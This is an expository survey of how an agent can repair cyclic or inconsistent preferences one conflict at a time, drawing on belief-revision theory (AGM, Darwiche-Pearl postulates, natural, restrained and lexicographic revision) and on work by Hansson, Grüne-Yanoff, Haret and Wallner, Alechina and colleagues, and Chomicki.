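# Repairing inconsistent preferences one conflict at a time: whether the process settles, whether order matters, and what survives

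## Inconsistent preferences and the idea of repairing them step by step

An agent prefers one thing to another when it judges the first to be better. An agent's preferences are inconsistent when no ranking of its options can agree with all of them. The usual case is a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. In a strong tradition in economics, preferences must be free of such circles to be rational. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have asked what an agent should do when its preferences clash, and a common answer is to change a few of them and leave the rest alone.

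An agent may not be able to repair all its inconsistent preferences at once. A person might notice one conflict, fix it, and find another a month later, perhaps one created by the first fix. Most of the theoretical tools for studying this step-by-step repair come from research on how beliefs change.

### Comparisons, ties and gaps

The basic unit is the comparison, a preference for one option over another. An option is anything the agent ranks, such as a meal, a job, or a state of the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff build everything else from one relation, "at least as good as". The agent prefers a to b when it considers a at least as good as b but does not consider b at least as good as a. When it considers each at least as good as the other, the two are tied.

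An agent's comparisons form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent holds a to be at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, it also holds a to be at least as good as c. Such a ranking, called a total preorder, allows ties. For example, a class list ordered by exam marks can have several pupils on the same mark.

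A failure of completeness is a gap, meaning a pair of options that the agent neither ranks nor considers equally good. The agent cannot name a favourite in either a tie or a gap, but a small improvement to one option breaks a tie and need not resolve a gap. Suppose a tenant is choosing between two flats in the same building, with the same layout and rent. She would happily toss a coin, and ten euros off one rent would decide it. Now suppose she compares one of these flats, which is near her work, with a flat across the city near her sister. She cannot say which she prefers, and ten euros off either rent does not change that. The first pair is a tie and the second is a gap. The discount decides the first case because anything better than one of two tied options is also better than the other. With a gap, an option can be better than one of the pair without being better than the other.

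This difference disappears under one definition of "equally good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), the logician Sören Halldén worked with two senses of the term in 1957. In the first, two options are equally good when neither is better than the other, so every gap counts as a tie. In the second, they are equally good when whatever beats one beats the other, and whatever loses to one loses to the other. The ten-euro test of the flats uses the second sense.

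Some gaps in an agent's preferences close in exactly one way once the agent reflects or learns more. Others could close in several ways, and some do not close at all, because the options have different advantages that the agent cannot weigh against each other. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff's example is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Many gaps are harmless. For example, someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best does not need to rank the other four. A repair procedure that can only produce complete rankings, with ties allowed, will fill all of these gaps, including the harmless ones.

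### Cycles

A conflict is a set of comparisons that are inconsistent when taken together. The main kind is the cycle, a series of options of any length in which each is preferred to the next and the last is preferred to the first. Preferences without cycles are called acyclic, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

Even a careful agent can have cyclic preferences if a different consideration decides each comparison. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff repeat an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is prettier, the second to the third because of its green ball, and the third to the first because of its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes' balls of the other two colours equally attractive.

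The best-known argument for getting rid of a cycle is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she can combine stamps with money and that, whatever she has already paid, she would pay some sum for the next swap. Critics have disputed both assumptions. A simpler problem remains without them. Within a cycle, she prefers some other option to each one, so she can't use her preferences to choose among them.

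Transitivity itself is open to dispute. Suppose a drinker who takes her coffee without sugar is offered a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she holds them equally good, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her ties are not transitive. This is a good objection to full transitivity, but it does not justify cycles of strict preference, since the example contains none. An agent could accept this objection and still have reason to break every such cycle it finds.

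### From revising beliefs to revising preferences

The standard theory of belief change is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it, the model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. When the agent revises by a new sentence, it accepts that sentence, keeps its beliefs consistent (unless the new sentence contradicts itself), and gives up as few earlier beliefs as it can. Suppose someone believes that the bakery opens every day and that today is Sunday, then learns that the bakery is shut on Sundays. She has to drop the belief that it opens every day, but she has no reason to doubt what day it is. Logic often doesn't settle which belief to drop, and the model then needs extra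 information, such as an order of entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up.

Hansson carried this scheme over to preferences in 1995, and he and Grüne-Yanoff developed it further. Belief revision already covers some changes of preference, such as when a diner stops wanting the sushi on her plate because she learns that the fish is old. But tastes also change with age, habit and company, without any new belief to explain the change. Preferences are connected much as beliefs are, so a change in one may force changes in others. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) mentions that the menu at his favourite lunch spot has 23 items, which makes 253 pairs. If he changes his mind about one pair, he needs a way to work out what happens to his preferences over the other 252.

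The models he compares all represent the agent's state as a formal structure that must satisfy constraints, such as transitivity. They then introduce a local change, typically one new preference, and adjust the structure to include it and satisfy the constraints again, while staying as close as possible to the old state.

His example has three restaurants. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and therefore Afghan to Chinese. After sampling the menus she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Leaving ties aside, three rankings would accommodate her:

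| New ranking | Old comparisons that she reverses |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Afghan over Chinese; Afghan over Bangladeshi |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Afghan over Chinese; Bangladeshi over Chinese |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | all three |

Hansson's model measures the distance between two states by the comparisons on which they differ, so it rules out the last ranking, which overturns everything she used to think. The first two are equally close to the old ranking, so the model does not choose between them. Belief revision theorists would normally break the tie using entrenchment, a priority order for what to keep. Hansson argued that such priorities suit preferences badly, because an agent can accommodate a new preference by moving either option. In this case, she can promote Chinese food or demote Afghan food. His model does let the agent mark some comparisons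 as the last to change, but without such a mark the two repairs remain tied.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for staying close to the old state. Working out a revision and then living by it takes effort, especially where appetite or habit is involved. Old preferences also reflect past reasoning that the agent may have forgotten. And people build plans, and to some extent their identity, on stable preferences. He treats these as reasons for a default, which leaves room for exceptions. If the Afghan and the Bangladeshi restaurant both have a Pakistani chef, then whatever turned the diner against one may well be a reason to rethink the other, and the complete reversal could be sensible. Hansson's model cannot easily express "if you change this comparison, change that one too".

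"As close as possible" also needs a measure of closeness. We could count the comparisons that are reversed, count the options the agent re-rates, or add up how far the ratings move. Suppose an agent ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D and then comes to prefer C to A. Moving A from first place to last re-rates only one option, so it is among the smallest possible changes by the second measure, but it reverses three comparisons when two would be enough. Grüne-Yanoff favors counting comparisons because the effort of changing preferences lies in changing comparisons. This measure also suits the repair of cycles. The other two start from a numerical rating of the options, and preferences that run in a circle have no such rating, since each number would have to be larger than itself. Comparisons can be counted whether or not the initial preferences form a ranking. A minimal repair is therefore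 one that changes as few comparisons as possible.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can make a repair smaller. Grüne-Yanoff describes two agents who both prefer A to B and B to C. The second also prefers A to C, while the first has never compared that pair. (This is possible only if the constraint is acyclicity, since transitivity would require the first agent to prefer A to C as well.) Both come to prefer C to B, so each reverses one preference. Then both come to prefer B to A. The first agent again reverses just one preference. The second now has a cycle, with A over C, C over B and B over A, and must also give up one of its older preferences, but nothing determines which. Three options and an appeal to intuition are limited support for a general claim, but the mechanism is clear, because an agent cannot be forced to give up a preference it never held.

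### Four options and six comparisons

Most of the difficulties of repeated repair appear in a small example with four options, a, b, c and d. An agent prefers a to b and c, b to c and d, c to d, and d to a. It has a strict preference in each of the six pairs, so it has no ties or gaps.

Five of the six comparisons agree with the ranking a, b, c, d. The sixth, d over a, contradicts it and creates two three-option cycles. In one, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. In the other, a beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. Preferring d over a also creates a cycle through all four options. Every option loses to at least one other, so the agent has no safe choice.

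Reversing the preference for d over a removes every cycle and leaves the ranking a, b, c, d. No other single reversal would do this, because d over a is the only comparison that all the cycles share.

Unlike in the restaurant case, no new preference has arrived here. The agent's preferences already conflict, and it wants to resolve the conflict. Belief revision has a separate operation for this, consolidation, which makes an inconsistent set of beliefs consistent by removing some of the more dispensable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that consolidation works only on a list of basic beliefs, not on a set that already contains all its consequences, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so all inconsistent sets of that kind are identical. The same problem arises for preferences. If the agent with four options drew every conclusion that transitivity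 allows, it would find each option better than every other, and better than itself. It could then no longer tell which comparisons it had started with, so it has to repair the original six comparisons without first drawing those conclusions.

Whether a preference is old or new also affects the size of the repair. If the agent had only just come to prefer d to a, the AGM scheme would require it to keep that comparison. It would then have to reverse at least two others, one in each three-option cycle, because the two cycles share no other comparison.

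Now suppose that the agent has noticed only the cycle through a, b and d. Reversing any one of the cycle's three comparisons breaks it with a single change, so minimality does not favour any of them. If the agent puts a over d, no cycles remain. If it puts b over a, it has changed a preference that it could have kept, and it still has to repair the cycle through a, c and d. Putting d over b is worse, because the a, c, d cycle remains and a new one appears in which d beats b, b beats c, and c beats d. All three reversals are minimal repairs of the cycle that the agent has noticed, but only putting a over d is the minimal repair of its preferences as a whole.

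So such a process may never stop. An agent that has just put d over b can respond to the new cycle by putting b back over d, which returns it to where it began. An endpoint is a state that calls for no further repair, and the process converges if it reaches an endpoint after finitely many steps. The four options above allow several endpoints, and which one the agent reaches may depend on the order of the repairs and on how it chooses between repairs of equal size. This is called path dependence in the literature on such processes. Along the way, the agent may also lose its ties, its gaps, and the independent values that kept any single aim from settling every choice.

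## Making a repair whose result can be repaired again

A single repair has to accept the new preference and remove the conflict. In a sequence, its result must also be usable as input to the next repair. If a procedure starts from one ranking and returns two, or returns comparisons that still contain a cycle, the agent cannot simply run it again. Minimal change can lead to either outcome.

### Two nearest rankings and no way to state them

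Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022), describe a streaming service that ranks an arthouse film (a) over a biopic (b), and the biopic over a comedy (c), for a user who then reports that she prefers the comedy to the arthouse film. This example has the same structure as the restaurant case. Of the rankings that put c above a, c-a-b and b-c-a each reverse two pairs from the original ranking, and c-b-a reverses three. The number of reversed pairs is called the Kendall tau distance.

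Their model stores preferences as a statement, which is a list of comparisons that must all hold. A statement fits every strict ranking that agrees with it. The original statement, "a over b and b over c", fits only a-b-c. The revised statement should fit only c-a-b and b-c-a, but no such statement exists. Those two rankings agree only on c over a, and a statement containing just that comparison also fits c-b-a, which minimal change had ruled out. Haret and Wallner prove that, in general, one statement can describe a set of rankings only if the set includes every ranking that respects the comparisons its members share.

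The agent could store only "c over a", but it would then lose information that the next repair needs. Suppose it later comes to prefer c to b. Only one of the two nearest rankings, c-a-b, agrees with this, so an agent that had kept both rankings would still prefer a to b. An agent that had stored only "c over a" would have no preference between a and b, although nothing it learned gave it a reason to drop its old preference for a.

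Another measure of distance would not help, provided it meets four conditions:

- D1: the distance between two rankings is the same in both directions.
- D2: renaming the options does not change the distance.
- D3: if one ranking is nearer than another by the count of reversed pairs, it is also nearer by this measure.
- D4: if two rankings begin or end in the same way, only the stretch where they differ counts.

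Haret and Wallner prove in Theorem 2 that no measure meeting all four conditions always gives a result that a single statement can describe. The proof needs only three options. Renaming a to c, b to a, and c to b turns a-b-c into c-a-b, and b-c-a into a-b-c. Renaming does not change distances (D2), so the distance from a-b-c to b-c-a equals the distance from c-a-b to a-b-c. Distance is also the same in both directions (D1), so b-c-a and c-a-b are equally far from a-b-c. Both are nearer to a-b-c than c-b-a is (D3), so the revision must return exactly those two rankings, and no single statement describes exactly those two. D4 extends the result to more options, because options that keep their places add nothing to the distances.

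The obvious condition to give up is D3. The "drastic" distance does this by treating any two different rankings as equally far apart. It always yields a single statement, but an agent facing a conflict then keeps the new preference and forgets all the old ones. Haret and Wallner report that, for three options, no other measure works, even if D3 is relaxed to allow such ties in distance. They conjecture that the same is true for more than three options.

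### Ranking the comparisons themselves

Their solution, following a suggestion by the economist Amartya Sen, is to assume that the agent has preferences among its preferences. Its state is now a complete strict ranking, and it orders the adjacent comparisons (those between neighbours in the ranking) by how firmly it holds them. To take in a new preference, the agent starts with that preference and every old comparison that forms no cycle with it. It then considers the adjacent comparisons from firmest to weakest, adding each one that creates no cycle and drawing whatever conclusions follow by transitivity as it goes.

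Suppose an agent with the ranking a-b-c-d accepts a new preference for c over a. The change doesn't affect d, which stays last. If the agent holds a over b most firmly, it adds that comparison next, giving the order c-a-b. It then has to leave out b over c, which contradicts that order, and ends with c-a-b-d. If it had held b over c more firmly than a over b, it would have ended with b-c-a-d. Either way, it has a complete ranking again.

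By Haret and Wallner's Theorem 3, a procedure satisfies four axioms exactly when an order of firmness can generate it. Two of the axioms matter most. The first allows the result to use only comparisons that come from the old ranking or the new statement, or follow from them, which excludes c-b-a-d. The second, a coherence condition, requires that if the result of revising by one statement already agrees with a further statement, revising by both at once gives the same result.

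The proof that the procedure always ends in a complete ranking works when the agent takes in one new comparison at a time, but it fails for some pairs taken in together. Suppose the agent with a-b-c-d takes in c over a and d over b together, and holds a over b most firmly, then c over d, then b over c. It ends with c at the top, b at the bottom, and no preference between a and d. Taking in the comparisons one at a time avoids this problem.

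Requiring an agent to have an order of firmness is demanding, partly because the order must be strict. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) allowed ties. In that version of the procedure, an agent with the ranking a-b-c that holds a over b and b over c equally firmly drops both preferences when it accepts c over a, which leaves b unranked. That version accepts only complete rankings as input, so the agent could not use it again on the result.

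The order also applies to only one ranking. Once the agent has moved from a-b-c-d to c-a-b-d, its adjacent comparisons are c over a, a over b, and b over d, and the old order covers only a over b. The formal model therefore assigns an order to every possible ranking in advance, which makes 24 orders for four options. The axioms don't require these orders to be related, so an agent could hold a over b most firmly before a repair and least firmly after it.

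A fixed rule could supply the missing orders. In the 2021 paper, Haret and Wallner sketch one, only as a proof of concept, that treats comparisons nearer the top of the ranking as firmer. With it, the streaming service would always choose c-a-b, whether or not the user felt more strongly about the arthouse film than about the biopic. Hansson's doubt about priorities among preferences applies here too, since a rule can always break the tie without giving the agent a reason for the outcome.

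Following firmness can change more of a ranking than necessary. Suppose an agent with the ranking a-b-c-d accepts d over a, and it holds b over c least firmly. The procedure keeps a over b and c over d, and ends with c-d-a-b. This reverses four pairs, whereas d-a-b-c would have reversed only three. The agent gets a result that it can repair again, but it makes a larger repair than it needed to.

### Withdrawing a preference at the lowest cost

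The task is easier for an agent that need not compare every pair of options. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, represent such an agent's state as a set of comparisons that must contain whatever follows by transitivity. Their basic operation is contraction, in which the agent stops holding a preference without adopting the opposite one. To revise its preferences, the agent withdraws the old preference that contradicts the new one, adds the new one, and then adds whatever follows by transitivity.

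Deleting a single comparison is often not enough. If an agent prefers x to z and z to y, it will derive x over y again after deleting it. Each option z between x and y provides one such derivation, and the agent has to delete one of its two comparisons. No comparison appears in two of these derivations, so the smallest possible number of deletions is:

cost of withdrawing "x over y" = 1 + the number of options z with x over z and z over y

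The agent can always reach this minimum by deleting every comparison that ranks an in-between option above y. To withdraw a tie between x and y, the agent has to delete two statements for each other option tied with x, because the set records each tie in both directions.

The paper's example is Alice, who ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. When she learns that bananas are far healthier than apples, she comes to prefer bananas to apples. She therefore has to withdraw her preference for apples over bananas and, because pears and oranges lie in between, two other preferences as well. Alechina and colleagues name two equally small ways to do this. Alice can delete either her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas or her preferences for apples over pears and oranges. There is a third way of the same size, and each of the three leads to a different ranking once she adds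 bananas over apples.

| Deleted along with apples over bananas | Alice's new ranking |
|---|---|
| pears over bananas, oranges over bananas | bananas, apples, pears, oranges |
| apples over pears, apples over oranges | pears, oranges, bananas, apples |
| apples over pears, oranges over bananas | pears, bananas, apples, oranges |

Their algorithm breaks the tie by always deleting the comparisons that place something over the less preferred option. For Alice, this moves bananas to the top. Hansson described two moves, promoting one option or demoting the other, and the algorithm always promotes. This choice is arbitrary, as any fixed choice would be, but it makes the procedure fast. With suitable look-up tables, the running time grows in proportion to the number of options. The result also has the same form as the starting state, so the agent can make another withdrawal from it.

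Successive withdrawals can delete more preferences than necessary, even when each one is minimal. Suppose an agent ranks a over b over c and wants to withdraw both a over c and a over b. If it begins with a over c, the algorithm also deletes b over c, and withdrawing a over b then leaves the agent with no preferences. Deleting only the two unwanted preferences would have been enough, because neither follows from b over c alone. To keep b over c, the agent would have to consider the second withdrawal when choosing what to delete in the first.

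In general, looking ahead takes a lot of computation. Alechina and colleagues prove that withdrawing a whole set of preferences with the fewest deletions is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They show this by translating a known hard problem about networks, that of cutting the fewest links so that no path connects any of several listed pairs of points. In the translation, options represent points and ties represent links. A similar proof covers "at least as good as", but both proofs rely on ties, so they do not settle the case of strict preferences alone. For sets of withdrawals whose order does not matter, however, the paper gives a fast algorithm.

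These results give an agent with limited time a reason to repair one conflict at a time, because each step is quick. But the agent may lose more preferences than it had to.

### Conflicts that come back

A repair can also seem to remove a conflict while leaving it in place. In *Database Querying under Changing Preferences*, Chomicki considers people who search a database, realise from the results that the preferences they entered were not quite right, then amend them and search again, perhaps many times. Each amended set of preferences is the input to the next amendment, so Chomicki asks when it remains a strict partial order, which is a transitive set of strict preferences in which no option is preferred to itself. Such an order may leave some pairs of options unranked.

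Suppose an agent's old preferences are b over c, c over a, and b over a, and the new one is a over b. Giving the new preference priority means deleting b over a. But b over c and c over a remain, and by transitivity they imply b over a again, so the agent now prefers a to b and b to a.

Chomicki distinguishes three types of conflict between strict partial orders, each a special case of the one before:

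- A 0-conflict is a direct disagreement, where the new preferences contain a over b and the old ones b over a.
- In a 1-conflict, the old preferences also lead from b to a through other options, and the new preferences reverse none of the links in that chain.
- In a 2-conflict, the new preferences have a chain of their own from a to b, and the old preferences reverse none of its links.

Which conflicts the agent can resolve depends on how it combines the old and new preferences. If it pools them, it resolves none. If it gives the new preferences priority, it resolves the 0-conflicts that are not 1-conflicts. It can also treat both sides equally and drop both comparisons wherever they disagree, which Chomicki calls Pareto composition. This resolves the 1-conflicts that are not 2-conflicts, but in a way the agent may not want, because the old chain from b to a survives, so the old preference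 returns and the new one is lost.

If an agent with transitive preferences takes in a single comparison, a conflict comes back exactly when some option lies between the two being compared. This is also when Alechina and colleagues' cost is greater than one. Swapping neighbours in a ranking is therefore safe. For any longer move, the agent must break a link in between, which it can do by taking in another comparison at the same time. In the example, adding c over b to the new preferences gives the ranking c-a-b, and adding a over c gives a-b-c.

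More complicated new preferences need further conditions. Chomicki's most useful condition concerns interval orders. A strict partial order is an interval order if, whenever x beats y and z beats w, either x beats w or z beats y. His main results when the new preferences take priority are as follows.

| New preferences | Old preferences | Conflicts that must be absent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
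| ranking with ties | ranking with ties | none | ranking with ties |
| ranking with ties | strict partial order | none | strict partial order |
| interval order | strict partial order | 1-conflicts | strict partial order, after adding what follows by transitivity |
| strict partial order | interval order | 0-conflicts | strict partial order, after adding what follows by transitivity |
| strict partial order | strict partial order | no guarantee, even without 0-conflicts | may contain a cycle |

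The last row is surprising. Suppose the old preferences rank a over b and c over d, and the new ones rank b over c and d over a. The two sides don't disagree about any pair, but together they form a cycle through all four options. Neither side is an interval order, because neither compares an option in one of its pairs with an option in the other. If either side were an interval order, any such cycle would reduce to a direct disagreement about one pair, which the absence of 0-conflicts rules out.

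Chomicki shows that adding the new preferences one at a time does not solve the problem, even though a single comparison always counts as an interval order. The agent can add b over c without trouble, but it then has the ranking a-b-c-d and therefore prefers a to d. When d over a arrives, it conflicts with that preference, which was not there at the start. If the agent drops a over d, the preference follows again from the ranking through b and c. Passing the test before the first repair therefore does not guarantee passing it before the second.

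His conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When none of them applies, Chomicki and Song's *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision* (2005) recommends working out everything that follows by transitivity and checking whether any option is preferred to itself. In one of its examples, a car buyer prefers newer cars within each make, then adds a preference for a Volkswagen over any other make of the same year. Neither preference is an interval order, but the check finds no cycle. It also shows that she now prefers a 2002 Volkswagen to a 1997 Kia, which neither preference implies by itself.

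Where their theorems apply, Chomicki and Song also find a single closest revision, so the agent needs no tie-break. Ties arise in the cases the theorems exclude. When a chain would bring a conflict back, the agent has to break one of its links, and minimal change often does not determine which.

The direct check matters for Alechina and colleagues' method as well. Their recipe for revision withdraws any old preference about the same pair as the new one. This is enough for strict preferences, but it can fail when there are ties. Suppose an agent prefers c to b, considers a and c equally good, and then comes to prefer b to a. It has no earlier preference about a and b, so the recipe withdraws nothing. By transitivity, the agent must now prefer c to a, which contradicts the tie.

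### What to settle before the first repair

An agent that expects to make many repairs must first choose how to represent its preferences. A complete ranking is easy to pass from one repair to the next, but it cannot leave any options uncompared. A set of comparisons that includes all its transitive consequences can, but it is no use to an agent whose preferences already contain cycles. That agent has to start with a plain list of its comparisons and should keep it until the cycles are gone.

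The repair process also needs a tie-break that covers states it has not reached yet. Ordering the current preferences by how firmly they are held is enough for only one repair. A general rule, such as always promoting the option that used to lose, keeps working after that, although it sometimes deletes more than looking further ahead would have required.

The check for returning conflicts should run on a copy of the list so that it doesn't change the original comparisons. In the example with four options and six comparisons, the check would reject two of the three equally small repairs of the first cycle and pass only a over d, which is the minimal repair of the whole list. With more options, there may be no single reversal that passes, and the agent must then either make a larger repair immediately or leave a conflict for later.

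## Choosing a rule for the whole sequence of repairs

An agent that repairs its preferences repeatedly needs a rule that takes any ranking and any new preference and returns another ranking. Researchers in iterated belief revision, the study of how beliefs should change over a series of discoveries, have proposed several such rules and have long disagreed about them. They usually represent an agent's state as a ranking of possible worlds by how plausible the agent finds them, with ties allowed. The agent believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked worlds.

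The same scheme works for preferences if options replace worlds. Learning that something is true then corresponds to coming to favour the options that share some feature. Suppose a diner ranks anchovy pasta (a) first, bean curry (b) second, and chicken pie (c) and dal (d) tied for last. She then comes to favour the vegetarian options, b and d.

### What a single repair leaves open

In ranking form, the AGM postulates determine only what goes to the top after a change, which is the best of the favoured options, here bean curry alone. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, point out that the postulates don't restrict the rest of the order. The diner could therefore rank the other three dishes in any of 13 ways, if ties are allowed. One of these rankings puts chicken pie second, although nothing has made it more attractive.

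*Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) discusses a rule that obeys all the AGM postulates but discards almost all earlier preferences. The rule keeps only two levels, the current favourites and everything else, so it can't record a second choice. When none of the newly favoured options is a current favourite, they all move to the top level.

AGM revision starts from a ranking but returns only a new set of beliefs. Friedman and Halpern observe in *Belief Revision* that many rankings have the same top. The new beliefs therefore do not determine the next revision.

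### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

In 1997 the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates to govern the rest of the ranking, stated as limits on what an agent may believe after two revisions. They proved that, for any rule that satisfies AGM, each postulate is equivalent to a condition on the ranking. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) restates this theorem.

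Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2019), in *A Conditional Perspective for Iterated Belief Contraction*, present the same postulates as limits on how conditional beliefs can change. These are beliefs about what the agent would conclude if it learned something further. For preferences, the counterpart of a conditional belief is a choice from a shorter menu.

| Postulate | Condition on the ranking | Effect on choices from a shorter menu |
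|---|---|---|
| C1 | Any two favoured options keep their order. | If only favoured options remain, the agent chooses as it would have before. |
| C2 | Any two other options keep their order. | If only other options remain, the agent chooses as it would have before. |
| C3 | A favoured option strictly above another option stays strictly above it. | If the agent's best options were all favoured, they still are. |
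| C4 | A favoured option at least as high as another option stays at least as high. | If the agent's best options included a favoured one, they still do. |

For the diner, these conditions reduce the 13 rankings to four. In all four, bean curry comes first, anchovy pasta stays above chicken pie, and dal does not fall below chicken pie. The four differ only in how far dal rises. It can stay tied with the pie, move between the pie and the pasta, tie with the pasta, or move above the pasta.

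C3 and C4 are easy to accept for preferences. A diner who comes to like vegetarian food has no reason to lower a vegetarian dish relative to a meat dish. C1 and C2 are harder to accept. Evidence that a sentence is true usually carries no information about which of the worlds that fit it are more likely, so the agent has no reason to reorder them. But a preference often changes for a reason that also affects how the agent ranks other options. If the diner turned to vegetarian food for her health, she might also come to rank dal above a creamy bean curry, and C1 does not allow this as part of the same repair. Grüne-Yanoff's example of two restaurants with a Pakistani chef raised the same difficulty. The diner can make the second change separately, but the rule does not prompt her to.

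Researchers dispute C2 more than C1. Jin and Thielscher defend C2 by asking why the order among the other options should change if the order among the favoured ones does not. They also show that only C2 excludes their forgetful two-level rule, which satisfies C1, C3 and C4.

### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

The best-known rules that satisfy all four postulates differ in how many options they move.

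- **Natural revision**, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the best of the favoured options to the top and leaves everything else as it was.
- **Restrained revision**, introduced by Booth and Meyer, does the same and also breaks every remaining tie between a favoured option and another option, putting the favoured one higher.
- **Lexicographic revision**, developed by Abhaya Nayak, moves all favoured options above all others and keeps the old order within each group.

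Applied to the diner's ranking of a, then b, then c and d tied, they give three different results.

| Rule | New ranking | Comparisons that change |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | b, then a, then c and d tied | b now beats a |
| Restrained | b, a, d, c | b now beats a; d now beats c |
| Lexicographic | b, d, a, c | b now beats a; d now beats c; d now beats a |

She orders the curry under all three rules. If the kitchen has run out of curry, she orders the pasta under natural or restrained revision and the dal under lexicographic revision. If the pasta has run out too, she has no preference between the pie and the dal under natural revision, but she orders the dal under restrained revision.

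### Taking in a single comparison

These rules expect a set of favoured options, whereas many repairs start from a comparison such as "c over a". To fit a comparison into the scheme, the agent can rank whole rankings instead of options. With three options there are six strict rankings. An agent that starts with a-b-c can order them by how many pairs each one reverses:

1. a-b-c (no reversals)
2. a-c-b and b-a-c (one)
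3. b-c-a and c-a-b (two)
4. c-b-a (three)

The agent's preferences are those shared by all the top rankings. Coming to prefer c to a means favouring the three rankings that place c above a, namely b-c-a, c-a-b and c-b-a. All three rules move b-c-a and c-a-b to the top. Natural and restrained revision leave c-b-a at the bottom, while lexicographic revision places it directly below the top two.

A ranking of rankings solves the problem Haret and Wallner found, because it can keep both b-c-a and c-a-b at the top until a later preference, such as c over b, separates them.

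The rules give different results at the third repair. Suppose the agent has adopted a preference for c over a, then one for c over b, and now comes to prefer b to a.

| New preference | Top under natural revision | Top under restrained revision | Top under lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| c over a | b-c-a and c-a-b | b-c-a and c-a-b | b-c-a and c-a-b |
| c over b | c-a-b | c-a-b | c-a-b |
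| b over a | b-c-a | b-c-a | c-b-a |

The three new preferences are compatible, since c-b-a satisfies them all. Natural and restrained revision nevertheless drop c over b, which the agent adopted only one step earlier. They do so because c-b-a is still at the bottom of the order of alternatives, where its distance from the original a-b-c put it. But c-b-a is the nearest candidate to the agent's current ranking, c-a-b, since it reverses one pair and b-c-a reverses two. An agent that remeasured distances before each repair would therefore reach c-b-a. So "as little change as possible" is ambiguous over a sequence, because the agent can stay close either to its latest ranking or to the whole order of alternatives it started with.

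The construction also works for preferences that begin in a cycle. The agent orders the strict rankings by how many of its comparisons each one contradicts, fewest first. In the earlier example with four options and six comparisons, a-b-c-d alone comes first because it contradicts only d over a. If the agent insists on d over a, three rankings tie for first: d-a-b-c, b-c-d-a and b-d-a-c, which each contradict two comparisons.

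The price is size, since ten options have more than 3.6 million strict rankings.

### The case for least change, and the independence postulate

Boutilier defends natural revision on the grounds that an agent should change its ranking only as much as accepting the input requires. In the diner's case, natural revision changes one comparison, and no rule that puts the curry first can change fewer. Darwiche and Pearl confirmed that keeping the ranking as similar as possible also minimizes changes in conditional beliefs. The argument applies to preferences at least as well as to beliefs. Grüne-Yanoff's reasons for conservatism, such as the effort of changing and the plans people build on stable preferences, concern comparisons directly and do not depend on evidence.

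Over several steps, however, natural revision can discard a great deal. As Friedman and Halpern describe it, when an input contradicts what the agent believes, the agent goes back to the last point at which the input would have been compatible with its beliefs, then acts as though it had learned nothing since.

Darwiche and Pearl's standard example involves a strange animal. It looks like a bird, so we believe it is one. It comes closer and we see it is red. An expert then tells us that it is not a bird. Under natural revision we stop believing that it is red, although the expert's verdict is irrelevant to its colour.

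Jin and Thielscher trace this to an unwanted dependence between beliefs. In their terms, one belief depends on another if the agent would lose the first on learning that the second is false. Redness did not depend on being a bird before we looked, but natural revision makes it do so. The Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow this because they only protect conditional beliefs the agent already has, and never require the agent to form a new one, such as "it would be red even if it were not a bird".

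Jin and Thielscher therefore proposed a further postulate, which they called independence, and Booth and Meyer arrived at it separately. In ranking form it reads:

> If a favoured option was at least as high as another option before the repair, it is strictly higher afterwards.

Independence implies both C3 and C4. Natural revision violates it in the diner's case, because dal and chicken pie were tied and stay tied after she comes to favour vegetarian food. Restrained and lexicographic revision satisfy it. Booth and Meyer show that restrained revision changes the ranking least among the rules that satisfy independence, C1 and C2.

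A version of the red bird example with preferences shows how far the argument carries over. A renter prefers flats on the south side of a building and does not care about balconies. She comes to favour flats with a balcony, and later, because of traffic noise, flats on the north side. At the first change, natural revision moves only the southern flats with balconies to the top, so the northern flats with and without balconies remain tied. They are still tied after the second change, so she has no preference between them. Under the other two rules, she ends up ranking the northern flats with balconies first.

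Whether natural revision went wrong here depends on why she wanted a balcony. Her preference should have survived the move to the north side if she wanted fresh air, but not if she wanted afternoon sun. The argument about the bird relies on colour and species being unrelated. The corresponding condition for preferences is that the value of one feature does not depend on the other, which is true of many pairs of features but not all. The postulate is therefore a sensible default for preferences, but it should allow exceptions.

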